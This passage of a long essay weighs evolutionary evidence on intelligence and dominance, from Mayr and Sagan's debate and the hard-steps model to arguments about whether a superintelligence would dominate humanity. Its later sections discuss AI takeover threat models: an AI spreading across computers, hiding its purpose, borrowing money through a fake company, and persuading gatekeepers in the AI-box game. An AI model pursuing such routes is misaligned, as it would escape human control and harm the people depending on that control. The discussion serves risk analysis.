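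In the ocean, by contrast, algae and other producers contain about 1.3 gigatonnes of carbon, and the organisms that depend on them contain about 5. Yet land plants fix only slightly more carbon each year than ocean producers, about 56 gigatonnes against 49. Dividing the stock by yearly production shows that carbon stays in land plants for about eight years on average and in ocean producers for about ten days. Trees therefore account for so much biomass largely because wood lasts, not because they grow much faster than algae.

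Biomass is also a poor measure of dominance. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon, and termites and one species of Antarctic krill about 0.05 each. Yet only humans have cleared enough land to help halve the world's plant biomass. Species rank differently on other measures, such as mass moved multiplied by distance. According to *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, the yearly total for passenger cars is about the same as for all living things moving their own bodies.

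Organisms can also transform the world without dominating it in this sense. Cyanobacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, which, as Dornhaus notes, caused a mass extinction. But they could not choose which organisms to harm or stop when the damage began.

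## Why human-level intelligence evolved once, and what followed

Many kinds of organism have changed the planet, but only one species has built a radio telescope. In *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1995), Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, and Sagan, an astronomer, agreed that life is probably common in the universe but disagreed about how often it becomes highly intelligent. Sagan supported the search for radio signals from other civilisations, while Mayr thought it almost certain to fail.

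### One species in 50 billion

Mayr estimated that perhaps 50 billion species have existed since life began, assuming that there are 30 million living species and that a species lasts about 100,000 years. Only one of them founded a civilisation. Animals split early into 60 to 80 major groups, and he thought that only the chordates, the group that includes vertebrates, had clearly produced intelligence. Among mammals, high intelligence appeared in one of about 24 orders. Eyes, by contrast, have evolved scores of times.

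He could think of only two explanations. Either natural selection does not favour high intelligence, or high intelligence is extraordinarily hard to acquire. He supported the first by noting that millions of species get along without it. He supported the second by pointing to the energy that brains use and the rare circumstances that our ancestors seem to have needed. According to one proposal he cited, they had to stop living in trees before their brains could grow, because only then were mothers' arms free to carry helpless infants.

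Sagan replied that, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and that the fossil record shows an overall trend towards intelligence. He accepted that the exact series of events that led to humans will never happen again, but argued that there may be many other routes to a species that can build radio telescopes. Even if each route is unlikely, it may be fairly likely that at least one succeeds. He also objected to counting bacteria as failures, since some of them were our ancestors.

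His strongest argument was that Mayr's figure of one in 50 billion is useful only if we can generalise from a single planet. If we can, Earth's example implies that a planet full of species produces a technological one well before its star dies.

The trend Sagan saw is weaker than he suggested. Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, notes that brains have grown larger in several animal groups but not all, and that some of the growth may be random drift.

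Another problem with Mayr's figure is that nobody knows how many chances human-like intelligence had to evolve. Dornhaus points out that the success rate is about one in 10 million if every living species had its own chance, but 100% if the whole planet had only one. Species are not independent attempts, because close relatives share most of their traits. For example, 10,000 species of moss provide little more evidence than one species about whether moss could evolve a brain.

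The first technological species would usually see only one origin, its own, even if such species were fairly common. If, for illustration, they arose at random once every 20 million years on average, the first would have about a 98.5% chance of still being alone after 300,000 years.

The long wait for human-level intelligence is harder to explain. Animals had existed for more than 500 million years before humans appeared, and at the hypothetical rate, about 25 other species should have evolved it first. Mayr's best evidence that high intelligence is hard to evolve is therefore how late it appeared, rather than how many species lack it.

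### Clever animals that stopped short

Complex cognition has evolved many times outside our own lineage, which suggests that intelligence is useful. According to Arold, capuchin monkeys, elephants, dolphins and some birds independently evolved mental and social abilities much like those of apes, although their brains are built differently. Researchers have recorded tool use in 104 species of bird. Some birds with brains that weigh less than 10 grams can use tools, remember particular events and predict what other birds will do.

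Octopuses are the most distantly related example. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note that the last common ancestor of octopuses and mammals was presumably a tiny marine worm with little intelligence. Octopuses nevertheless use tools and behave in complex ways, though Mayr doubted that they counted as an example.

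The human brain does not seem to have needed radically new biology either. Arold describes it as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, which gets its size mainly by growing at the foetal rate into early infancy. When researchers gave mice a human-like pattern of activity in a single gene, *Pax6*, the mice produced more of the cells from which neurons develop, much as primates do. This suggests that the genetic changes behind a larger brain can be fairly simple, although more neurons would not necessarily make a mouse cleverer.

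This evidence counts against both of Mayr's explanations as he put them. Natural selection has repeatedly favoured a good deal of intelligence, and many of its components were not especially hard to evolve. But apes, crows and dolphins all remained well below human-level intelligence. Arold observes that the other clever lineages have stayed at about the same level, often for many millions of years.

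The earlier model of optimal cognitive capacity predicts such a plateau. Mayr could therefore be right that selection seldom favours more intelligence than a crow has, even though selection made crows as intelligent as they are.

A clever animal's other traits may limit what it gains from becoming more intelligent. A dolphin can carry a sponge on its snout for protection, but it cannot make fire underwater. Most octopuses live for only a year or two and die before they could teach their young, so each one has to learn for itself. Arold argues that none of the requirements for human-level intelligence, such as free hands, tools and a complex social life, is unique to our ancestors. He accepts that the combination is uncommon and that nobody can yet calculate how uncommon.

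### The hard-steps model

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to use the timing of human evolution to work out how unlikely it was. The Sun will burn steadily for about 10 billion years in total, and humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old. Carter saw no reason for evolution to take about as long as a star lasts. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. He concluded that it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, so most planets never produce it and those that do tend to produce it late.

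Carter attributed the delay to a few hard steps. His later paper, *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), defines such a step as one "against the odds within the allowed time". If intelligence requires two steps in order, each taking 50 billion years on average, and a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, the first step has about a 10% chance of happening in time. Both happen on only about one such planet in 200.

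On those lucky planets, the steps tend to be evenly spaced. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average time of step m in a series of n as

m × t / (n + 1)

where t is how long the planet stays habitable. The last of n steps therefore comes, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way through. With one hard step that is halfway, close to where Carter placed us. But later research suggests that the Earth will become uninhabitable long before the Sun burns out, perhaps in about a billion years. Humans then appeared about 80% of the way through, which fits four steps best.

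Watson argues that four is too many, because some steps had to wait for others to take effect. Cyanobacteria began releasing oxygen long before it built up in the air, for instance. If such delays add up to D, the average time of the last step becomes

(n × t + D) / (n + 1)

With t at 5.7 billion years and D at 1.5 billion, the best fit falls to between two and three. Watson's candidates are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, and the combination of traits that separates humans from other apes. The model allows wide variation around these averages, so our one date is weak evidence for any particular number.

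Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. A trait may appear to have evolved only once even if it was not improbable. The first lineage to evolve it may have filled the available niche and kept others out, or the trait may have evolved several times, with only one lineage surviving to the present.

They use *Paulinella* to show how evidence of an evolutionary event could be lost. This amoeba acquired photosynthetic bacteria about 100 million years ago and now uses them much as a plant uses its chloroplasts. The ancestors of plants had done the same more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated that as a unique event. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out long ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.

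Mills and colleagues argue that evolution took so long because the Earth took so long to become suitable. Judging by the highest settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently. Open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably held enough oxygen for either only in the last 400 million years or so, about 9% of the planet's history. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and Watson calls their alternative defensible. If astronomers found many planets with oxygen produced by life, that would be strong evidence against Watson's version of the model.

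A lack of oxygen explains why humans could not have evolved 2 billion years ago, but not why no technological species appeared in the 400 million years after there was enough to breathe. Humans cannot have prevented other species from becoming intelligent for most of that time, because humans did not yet exist. Mills and colleagues suggest that an industrial civilisation from that period might have left no clear trace, but this would only explain why evidence is missing, and there is no fossil evidence that one existed. A long series of ordinary steps, each taking tens of millions of years, could also explain the delay.

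The model helps to distinguish how hard a trait is to evolve from how useful it is, which Mayr's comparison with eyes does not do. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis appears to have evolved only once, yet the organisms that use it, including plants, now make up most of the living matter on Earth. A trait can be extremely valuable and still be very hard to evolve, so a single origin is not evidence against natural selection favouring intelligence.

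### Why our ancestors' brains grew

Our ancestors' brains grew from about 400–500 cubic centimetres to 1,300–1,500, with most of the growth in the past 2 million years. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* takes this as a sign of unusually strong and long-lasting selection for larger brains. The selection was certainly long-lasting, but if a generation lasted 25 years, brains grew by an average of only about a hundredth of a cubic centimetre per generation. By comparison, artificial selection changed brain size in Kotrschal's guppies by 9% in two generations. Weak selection could have produced the human brain if it acted in the same direction for long enough.

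Biologists have several explanations for why the human brain kept getting larger. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains that it is hard to choose between them because nobody can repeat human evolution, and what enlarged brains in other animals may not be what enlarged ours. A correlation between group size and brain size also leaves the cause unclear, since life in large groups may favour larger brains, or larger brains may let animals live in large groups.

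Social competition is one of the best-known explanations for human intelligence. Apes and monkeys that live in larger groups tend to have a larger cortex, perhaps because they have more allies and rivals to keep track of. If our ancestors lived in unusually large groups, they may have needed to outwit one another, and each gain would have raised the standard for everyone else. Dornhaus is doubtful, because group size predicts cognition poorly in carnivores, birds and insects. She also rejects life on the African savannah as a sufficient explanation, because many other large mammals live there and none came close to human intelligence.

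Cumulative culture creates a different kind of feedback. Many animals learn from one another, but people add to what they learn and pass on the improved version. As useful knowledge accumulates, an individual gains more from a brain that can absorb it, and larger brains then add to that knowledge. In terms of the earlier model, culture raises the benefit of each unit of capacity, so the optimal capacity keeps rising. This would explain why capacity kept increasing in our lineage while it levelled off in others, but not why cumulative culture began in ours.

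González-Forero and Gómez-Robles describe a mathematical model that tests some of these ideas. Each simulated female divides her energy among her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain stores skills that help her get more energy. The model reproduces many features of brain and body growth in six human and near-human species. In the model, cumulative culture and difficulty in getting food drive brain growth, while cooperation and competition do not.

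Selection in the model acts directly only on fertility, and brain size increases as a by-product because the two are linked during development. The model assumes that an individual's chance of survival never changes, so it cannot show whether larger brains evolved because they kept people alive. It also treats the population as females that reproduce without mating, so it leaves out mate choice.

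Dornhaus finds mate choice the most plausible explanation. If people preferred clever partners, intelligence could have become exaggerated like a peacock's tail, even if it did little for survival. That would explain why our brains grew so quickly and our close relatives' did not. It would also explain why human-level intelligence is rare, because the trait a species comes to prefer in mates is largely arbitrary.

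A human brain uses most of a newborn's resting energy, many years before it can help attract a mate, whereas a peacock grows his long tail only when he is old enough to breed. Intelligence also has obvious uses that a tail lacks. Mate choice may still have contributed to the evolution of intelligence, and *The evolution of language by sexual selection* presents mate choice as one cause that could have worked alongside many others.

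Arold asks instead why other species did not evolve human-level intelligence. He proposes that the social and emotional complexity that goes with high intelligence becomes harmful as it increases. Capuchin monkeys, for example, learn from one another and defend themselves well as a group, but they also spend much of their time on unproductive social behaviour, and fights with other capuchins are their main cause of death.

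Intelligent animals can also lose the benefits of their intelligence by using up their food. Long-tailed macaques on some islands in Thailand crack shellfish with stone tools, and do it so well that the shellfish are becoming smaller and scarcer. If that continues, the tools may stop being worth using. Arold speculates that early humans escaped such problems because they evolved larger brains quickly while they were thinly spread, typically at about 10 people per 100 square kilometres, and so competed less with one another.

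These examples do not test the idea. Researchers would need to compare many species to see whether the most intelligent species suffer more when crowded. Arold also cites the frequency of human mental illness, but this is weak support without similar records for other animals.

### A long time with few people

Intelligence did not lead straight to human dominance. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but the population was small for most of that time. If there were roughly 10,000 people at the start and 5 million when farming began about 10,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of only 0.002% a year, or about 0.05% per generation. Between then and now, it grew from 5 million to about 8 billion, an average of about 0.07% a year, roughly 35 times as fast.

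Dornhaus notes that early humans did not become more numerous as their brains expanded, and may even have come close to dying out. She takes this as a sign that intelligence did little for survival. But as explained earlier, a trait that raises relative fitness can spread without making the population grow, so intelligence could still have helped the people who had it.

Human behaviour may also have become fully modern later than human bodies did. Dornhaus dates the first wide variety of stone tools, along with jewellery and signs of ritual, to about 50,000 years ago, although estimates for the origin of human-like intelligence go back as far as 250,000 years. Even if the later date is right, people lived as foragers for another 40,000 years. Their brains were about as large as ours, so brain size cannot explain the difference between their population and ours.

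The main changes were in what people knew and how they got their food. According to Dornhaus, researchers most often attribute our effect on the planet to our partnership with domesticated plants and animals, and next most often to cooperation and culture. At 10 people per 100 square kilometres, all the ice-free land on Earth would hold only about 13 million people. Farmers can live far more densely because they replace wild plants with ones they can eat. Larger populations also include more people who might invent something, and language lets others learn of an invention without rediscovering it.

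Farming does not require intelligence, since some ants with tiny brains grow fungus for food. But ants had to evolve their way of farming, while people took up new crops and animals within a few thousand years and taught their neighbours to do the same. Intelligence seems to have mattered largely because it let people change their way of life without waiting for their genes to change.

### Effects on other species

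Humans began to affect large animals before farming increased the human population. In Australia, most of the large-mammal extinctions described earlier happened tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, although researchers still disagree about how much hunting contributed.

A few hunters could have been enough to push an elephant population into decline. Suppose an area of 100 square kilometres held 100 elephants and 10 people, the density Arold gives. By the earlier calculation for Samburu, an elephant population stops growing if an extra 2% of it dies each year. The 10 people could therefore stop the growth by killing two elephants a year between them, and killing three would start a decline.

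Farming extended these effects to far more species. Dornhaus reports that domesticated mammals now outweigh wild land mammals by about ten to one. People have also helped halve the world's plant biomass, mostly by replacing forest and other natural vegetation with fields and pasture.

The livestock figure also shows that a species can be abundant without being dominant. Cattle are among the most numerous large mammals that have ever lived, and they live on every continent except Antarctica. Yet people decide how many there are, where they live and which of them breed. Cattle are this numerous because they are useful to humans, and their population would shrink to a small fraction of its size if people stopped wanting beef and milk.

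Some of the species that disappeared were close relatives of ours, including Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as ours. Researchers debate whether our species was responsible for their extinction. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-level intelligence may have evolved more than once among our relatives, and that *Homo sapiens* then drove the others to extinction by taking over their niche. Sagan made a similar point about the Aztecs. Europeans destroyed their civilisation, so nobody can know whether they would eventually have built radio telescopes.

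### What one case can show

Humans show that a species with human-level intelligence can come to dominate other large animals, but not how often that would happen. If only 5% of such species ever became dominant, the first one we looked at would still have a one in 20 chance of being dominant, so one success rules out very little.

Human-level intelligence has a less impressive record if we count the Neanderthals as a separate case, because they went extinct while *Homo sapiens* succeeded. The small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia might be another such case. According to Arold, it made tools as advanced as those of relatives with brains three times as large, and it also died out. But if *Homo sapiens* eliminated these species, their extinction also shows how one intelligent species can prevent another from becoming dominant.

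For most of human history, intelligence did not give people control over most other species, so it was not enough by itself. It was probably necessary, because our control over other animals and plants depends on accumulated knowledge, and no other species has built up knowledge in the same way. People also had hands, language, long lives and animals they could tame, and with only one case we cannot tell how much each of these mattered.

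Cooperation may be the hardest factor to separate from intelligence. Dornhaus points out that the two can evolve independently, since some microbes and insects are highly cooperative and some fairly intelligent animals live alone. People cooperate in large groups with non-relatives, which is rare in other animals. An equally intelligent species whose members would not share food or knowledge with strangers might never have become more common than early humans were.

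## Does the evolutionary record count against domination by a superintelligence?

Some people expect a superintelligence to treat humans much as humans have treated other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that our species owes its dominant position to abilities that other animals' brains lack. He warned that machines with greater general intelligence than ours could become too powerful for us to control. He thinks our fate would then depend on the machines, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. Campanella (2024) calls this the gorilla problem.

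The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes Bostrom's fears as evolutionary "in their simplest form", because he worries that a smarter competitor will outmatch humanity. A biologist could reply that smarter competitors often don't win. To see how much that reply achieves, it helps to set out the argument in premises:

1. Humans control other species because humans are more intelligent.
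2. A superintelligence would exceed humans by at least as much as humans exceed other animals, and would think far faster.
3. An advantage that large gives control over the less intelligent side.

If all three are true, a superintelligence would control humanity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, whereas they put the fastest neurons at about a hundred firings a second. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing, it would still be 10,000 times as fast as the neuron at a billion operations a second. It could do a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration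 of what physics allows, not as a forecast. The comparison covers only the signal a neuron sends, not the processing that determines whether it sends one.

They add that machines would not need sleep and could copy themselves and share what each copy learned. They also think a much smaller advantage might be enough. The Spanish conquistadors, for example, overpowered the Aztecs and Incas, who had the same kind of brain. But the conquistadors also had many local allies and carried diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity. If one group can dominate another without being cleverer, we should be careful about crediting intelligence alone for our control over other species. A machine with allies might also need less of an intellectual advantage.

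### Intelligence seldom repays its cost

In a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, one commenter observed that only a few dozen species have developed intelligence. The commenter took this as a sign that intelligence generally has large drawbacks, so an AI might gain little by acquiring more of it. The discussion followed the post *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. An intelligence explosion happens when an AI repeatedly makes itself more intelligent, and each improvement helps it make the next.

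The earlier model of optimal capacity supports part of this. But in that model, the best amount depends on the burden each unit of capacity imposes, and that burden is different for machines. A human brain uses roughly 400 calories a day. An animal whose brain used 1,000 times as much would have to find 400,000 calories a day and would starve. A machine using that much energy would need less than $50 of electricity a day, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

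Birth also limits the size of human brains, because a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, while a computer can fill a warehouse. Natural selection has to work in small steps, none of which can reduce fitness much, but engineers can spend years on a design that is useless until they finish it, as long as someone pays them. Another commenter in the discussion noted that nothing in evolution corresponds to the atomic bomb or the Saturn V rocket.

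The value of intelligence also depends on how much it controls. One commenter imagined a program that makes a device 5% more efficient but needs a kilowatt of computing power to run. In a robot vacuum cleaner that uses 30 watts, the program would save only 1.5 watts, far less than it uses. In a power station that produces a billion watts, it would gain 50 million. A monkey's brain controls only one monkey, but a machine could control factories or power grids, so a level of intelligence that would use more energy than it gained for a monkey could still be worthwhile for the machine.

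The post made a better argument, which does not depend on animals. Each discovery may be harder to make than the last, so an AI could need ever larger improvements to keep advancing at the same rate. A commenter gave a mathematical reason to take this seriously. Designing circuits involves problems like the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 about 60 million billion. Making a computer a million times faster would let it check every route for only about four more cities.

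Engineers, though, use shortcuts that find good routes through very large numbers of cities without checking every route, and the commenter accepted that the problems an AI met might be easier than the worst cases. Diminishing returns could well slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. But they would protect us from domination only if they set in before machines were far ahead of us, and we cannot tell from animal brains where they would set in.

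An AI might not need an intelligence explosion to dominate. Another commenter pointed out that a capable system could spread across the world's existing computers without becoming any smarter. AI's present failures are also not necessarily lasting limits. The post asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, and a later commenter replied that one now had.

### Simple organisms outlast and outweigh us

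Humans do badly on persistence, Klotz's preferred measure of success. We do no better on abundance, since the world's bacteria contain more than 1,000 times as much carbon as all humans combined.

However, people who fear a superintelligence worry about dominance, and a species can be old or abundant without being dominant. The smallpox virus infected people for many centuries, but that long history did not protect it from the vaccination campaign that eliminated it in the 1970s. If machines took control of the Earth's resources and broke down after 1,000 years, horseshoe crabs would have existed for far longer, but that would not help the people who had lived under the machines.

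Abundant organisms do show that greater intelligence has limits. People have never eradicated rats, mosquitoes or most of the bacteria that make us ill, although we are far more intelligent than any of them. These organisms breed quickly, live almost everywhere and evolve resistance to the poisons and drugs we use against them, so bacteria are much harder for us to control than elephants are.

Unfortunately, humans have more in common with elephants. We are large, take well over a decade to mature, usually have one child at a time and need a lot of food and clean water. Many of the mammals that died out as people spread across the world were also large and slow to breed. We have one defence they lacked, which is the ability to recognise a threat in advance and organise against it. But that ability is itself a form of intelligence, and the argument assumes that a superintelligence would have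 far more of it.

### When slow organisms live beside fast ones

Sloths share their forests with monkeys and eagles, and trees can live for thousands of years among fungi that reproduce within days. To judge whether humans could live beside much faster machines in the same way, we need to know why these slow organisms survive.

Many slow organisms survive because faster ones have little use for their food or habitat, as with sloths and bristlecone pines. Others survive because faster organisms need them. Bees, for example, would starve if they destroyed the plants they visit.

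When neither condition holds, slow organisms can disappear quickly. The fungus that killed billions of American chestnuts fed on the trees but did not need those particular trees to stay healthy to survive. Whalers hunted blue whales for what was in their bodies and could make a living from other species when blue whales became rare. The fungus had no intelligence, so speed and a conflict of interests can be enough to overwhelm a slow species.

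Yudkowsky and Soares write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that the most likely outcome is that a superintelligence consumes the Earth for resources and wipes us out in the process. It would not have to hate us, just as a farmer who clears a forest usually has nothing against the gorillas in it. Computers need electricity, metal, land and often water for cooling, and people need most of these too.

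The LessWrong post expresses less concern. It argues that an AI whose goal was to calculate digits of pi, for example, would not necessarily try to take over the universe to calculate them faster. It adds that designers might limit how much time, space and energy the AI could use. Commenters replied that people build machines to work quickly and that an AI might change its own limits. Whether an AI's interests would conflict with ours therefore depends on its goals and whether its limits hold. Animals are weak evidence about either. They all inherit a drive to feed and reproduce, whereas a machine's goals come from how people design and train it.

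A new superintelligence's dependence on people would probably protect us at first. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would probably need humans to let it work. People run the mines, chip factories and power stations that computers rely on, and could in principle refuse to do so. But they would have to notice the danger and agree to act, and the AI might persuade them not to.

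In 2002, Yudkowsky tested whether a person playing an AI locked in a box could persuade a gatekeeper to let it out within two hours. At least two gatekeepers opened the box, even though they knew that the AI was supposed to be dangerous and that it could offer them nothing of value. The game had too few players to show how often a real attempt would succeed, but it is a reason to doubt that people who control a machine's access to the world would always use that control.

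Once machines could maintain themselves, they would no longer depend on us. Even while they do depend on us, that may ensure only that we survive. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare us to chickens. People have no better way to make eggs than to keep hens, so hens are safe from extinction, but many live in terrible conditions because this makes eggs cheaper. Breeders have also given some chickens breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

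Yudkowsky and Soares criticise the hope that an AI would keep us because we produce something it values, such as art or new truths. If it wanted art, it could probably find a source that needs fewer resources than eight billion people living as they please. Even if only humans could supply what it wanted, it might prefer to breed different humans and keep them on fewer resources.

Humans and machines could also coexist if the machines cared about us. Gorillas survive today partly because some people want them to and pay for their protection. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider an AI that uses a millionth or a billionth of the universe's resources to let free people get what they want. Even a billionth would be plenty, since a billionth of 100 billion galaxies is 100 galaxies. But in *Resources for Chapter 5*, they doubt that an AI would care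 about us even that much.

Dependence is the only one of these conditions that we can confidently expect to hold at the start, and it is also the most likely to weaken as machines improve. The machine's goals determine whether the others hold. Coexistence in nature therefore shows that domination by the faster side is avoidable, but it gives little reason to expect that we would avoid it without effort.

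### Many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his website, The Technium, that the comparison is confused. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do.

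Kelly expects machines to surpass us in many kinds of thinking but not all, because engineers cannot make one system best at everything. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution. As a group, those machines can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

Some of the animal evidence supports him. The mouse lemurs and striped mice described earlier did not show one general ability across all their tests. But a competitor can dominate us without being better at everything. A chickadee may well remember hiding places better than we do, but this gives it no power over us. In an article about Bostrom's work, the Oxford Martin School notes that gorillas are stronger than people, and that our slightly more sophisticated brains became a much greater advantage through thousands of years of toolmaking.

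Domination depends on whether machines exceed us in abilities such as planning, persuasion and technology. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough. A single machine would not need every ability, because several specialised systems could work together, just as a factory combines machines that each do one job.

Kelly also asks why the limit of intelligence shouldn't be at or just above the human level. Laughlin's view that our thinnest axons are already close to their smallest workable size gives Kelly some support. But that limit applies to neurons, and transistors work differently and are already much faster.

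His claim that nothing showed AI performance growing exponentially is also out of date. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that the length of task AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every three months since 2024. This does not refute his point that intelligence has many dimensions, because METR measures only certain kinds of work.

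### What thinking alone cannot do

Kelly's strongest objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that a lack of intelligence is all that holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading everything scientists have published. Someone has to do experiments, and cells take days, months or years to respond. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still need data from a particle collider. Simulations help, but they run quickly only because they leave things out, and someone has to check them against reality.

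A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a project needs T months of thinking and E months of experiments, one after the other, a machine that thinks s times as fast will finish it in

E + T/s

months. Suppose a ten-month project consists of nine months of thinking and one month of experiments. With s at 10,000, the thinking takes about 40 minutes, but the project still takes a month. The machine finishes only ten times as fast as people would, and making it think faster still would hardly change that. Similarly, large animals gain little from faster vision if their bodies can't turn any faster.

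Yudkowsky and Soares accept that experiments limit an AI but think they limit it less than people assume. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they point to Einstein, who worked out the theory of relativity from very little data. A more intelligent scientist may need fewer experiments and choose better ones. If the machine in the example needed only a third as much experimentation, it would be 30 times as fast as people. It could also run several experiments at once.

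Einstein is a favourable example of what intelligence can achieve, though. He had centuries of other people's measurements to use, and astronomers still had to observe an eclipse to test his theory of gravity. Physics also has unusually simple laws. A biologist predicting how a new drug affects the liver can't start from such a short set of equations.

Domination may not require much new science. Ancient hunters killed mammoths without understanding mammoth biology. A machine could use existing knowledge and would only need to be fast enough to stay ahead of the people trying to stop it. A tenfold advantage in planning and research could be decisive, even though it is 1,000 times smaller than the machine's advantage in thinking speed.

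The machine would still need equipment, which would be a serious obstacle according to the LessWrong post. An AI without its own advanced manufacturing technology would have to buy shares in chipmakers, rely on people for many tasks and hide its purpose from them, all before it had the intelligence it was trying to gain. A commenter replied that an AI with a convincing business plan or a fake company might be able to borrow a great deal of money. It could spend that money on laboratories, computers and human labour, so a shortage of equipment could delay an AI without stopping it, but the delay would matter because it would give people time to notice.

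In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) raises the related problem that the most powerful people are seldom the best at abstract reasoning. "The physicists are not running the world," he writes. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their authority and cooperate with them. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him.

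Patel notes that if we instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many areas, Stalin might count as the most intelligent person who ever lived. It would also be true by definition that the more intelligent side tends to get its way, much as Gershenson's broad definition made it true that intelligence aids survival.

In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence broadly, as whatever separates human brains from mouse brains. This includes charisma and the skill to aim a rifle, as well as being good at physics. The definition answers the complaint that clever people don't run the world, but it also sets a higher standard for machines. An AI that was brilliant at physics and programming but couldn't win anyone's trust would not be a superintelligence in their sense. Patel observes that developers currently train AI for specific valuable tasks,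 such as programming, and he doubts that skill at these has much to do with power.

A commenter on Patel's essay replied that machines could gain the benefits of cooperation in another way. Someone who understands physics may know little about politics, and vice versa, so people have to combine their abilities through institutions. One AI might have both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies. If the copies shared a goal, they would not have to win one another's trust as strangers do. That is a real advantage over early humans, but it assumes that the copies share a goal and that people let them run.

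### Intelligence that endangers itself

Klotz gives a different reason to doubt the value of general intelligence. He argues that it seems to be the only biological strategy that creates threats to the survival of the species that has it, and calls this the existential risk paradox. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming, then only about 10,000 more to develop nuclear weapons. He also lists engineered diseases, climate change and AI as dangers.

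Klotz thinks that the danger comes from intelligence itself. The knowledge that lets people cure a disease can also let them make a worse one, and a species that can change its surroundings in powerful ways can't predict all the results. Most people who worry about AI worry about misalignment, where a machine's goals conflict with those of its makers, but he thinks even a well-aligned AI could bring disaster to itself and to us. He says that nobody knows how to separate the benefits of intelligence from its risks, which is his reply to the suggestion that engineers could design a safer kind.

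Other organisms can also endanger themselves, and in the models of evolutionary suicide described earlier, this requires no intelligence. People have invented unusually many ways to destroy themselves, and unusually quickly, but they are again a single case. Klotz thinks our history suggests that dangers arrive faster than solutions. That may be right, though we have survived all of these dangers so far.

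He finds further support in the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which would make sense if intelligent species usually destroyed themselves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion worked through how much this should change our minds. Suppose we start with these probabilities, which are only for illustration:

| Possibility | Before looking at the sky | After seeing no one |
|---|---|---|
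| Intelligent life is common and visible | 20% | 0% |
| It is common but hides or cannot travel | 5% | 6.25% |
| It is common but destroys itself | 5% | 6.25% |
| It is rare | 70% | 87.5% |

The absence of aliens rules out the first possibility and makes the others proportionally more likely. The probability of self-destruction rises only slightly, because intelligent life seldom evolving would explain the absence equally well. Someone who initially thought intelligence evolves much more often would end up with a higher probability of self-destruction.

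Even if Klotz is right that a superintelligence would eventually destroy itself, we would be safe only if it did so before gaining control and without harming us. If it had a 1% chance of destroying itself each year and needed ten years to take control of the resources people depend on, it would have about a 90% chance of succeeding first. Even with a 10% chance of self-destruction each year, it would have about a 35% chance.

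A superintelligence's failure could also kill us, because we would share a planet with it and a nuclear war or an engineered plague would not affect only the side that started it. Gorillas are similarly exposed to most of the existential risks that people have created. Klotz thinks that an artificial general intelligence could add to existing dangers. His paradox is therefore a reason for caution about building one, but it does not show that we would be safe if somebody did.

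### Which premise the biology weakens

The evolutionary evidence counts most strongly against the claim that humans control other species because of intelligence. The human record suggests that intelligence alone was not enough, and that humans also needed accumulated knowledge and cooperation. Gorillas lived on the same continent as *Homo sapiens* for hundreds of thousands of years and became endangered only recently.

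The history of early humans is weaker evidence against domination than it might seem, because a superintelligence would not start where they did. Early humans had to build up their knowledge over thousands of generations. An AI can learn from most of what people have written, and might copy itself instead of waiting for children to grow up. The more serious question is whether it could also get the cooperation and equipment it needed, which is why Kelly's and Patel's objections are stronger than those about plants and bacteria.

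Biology has little bearing on whether machines could far exceed us. Animals show how the benefits and drawbacks of intelligence balance out for bodies that have to feed themselves, and that balance is different for machines.

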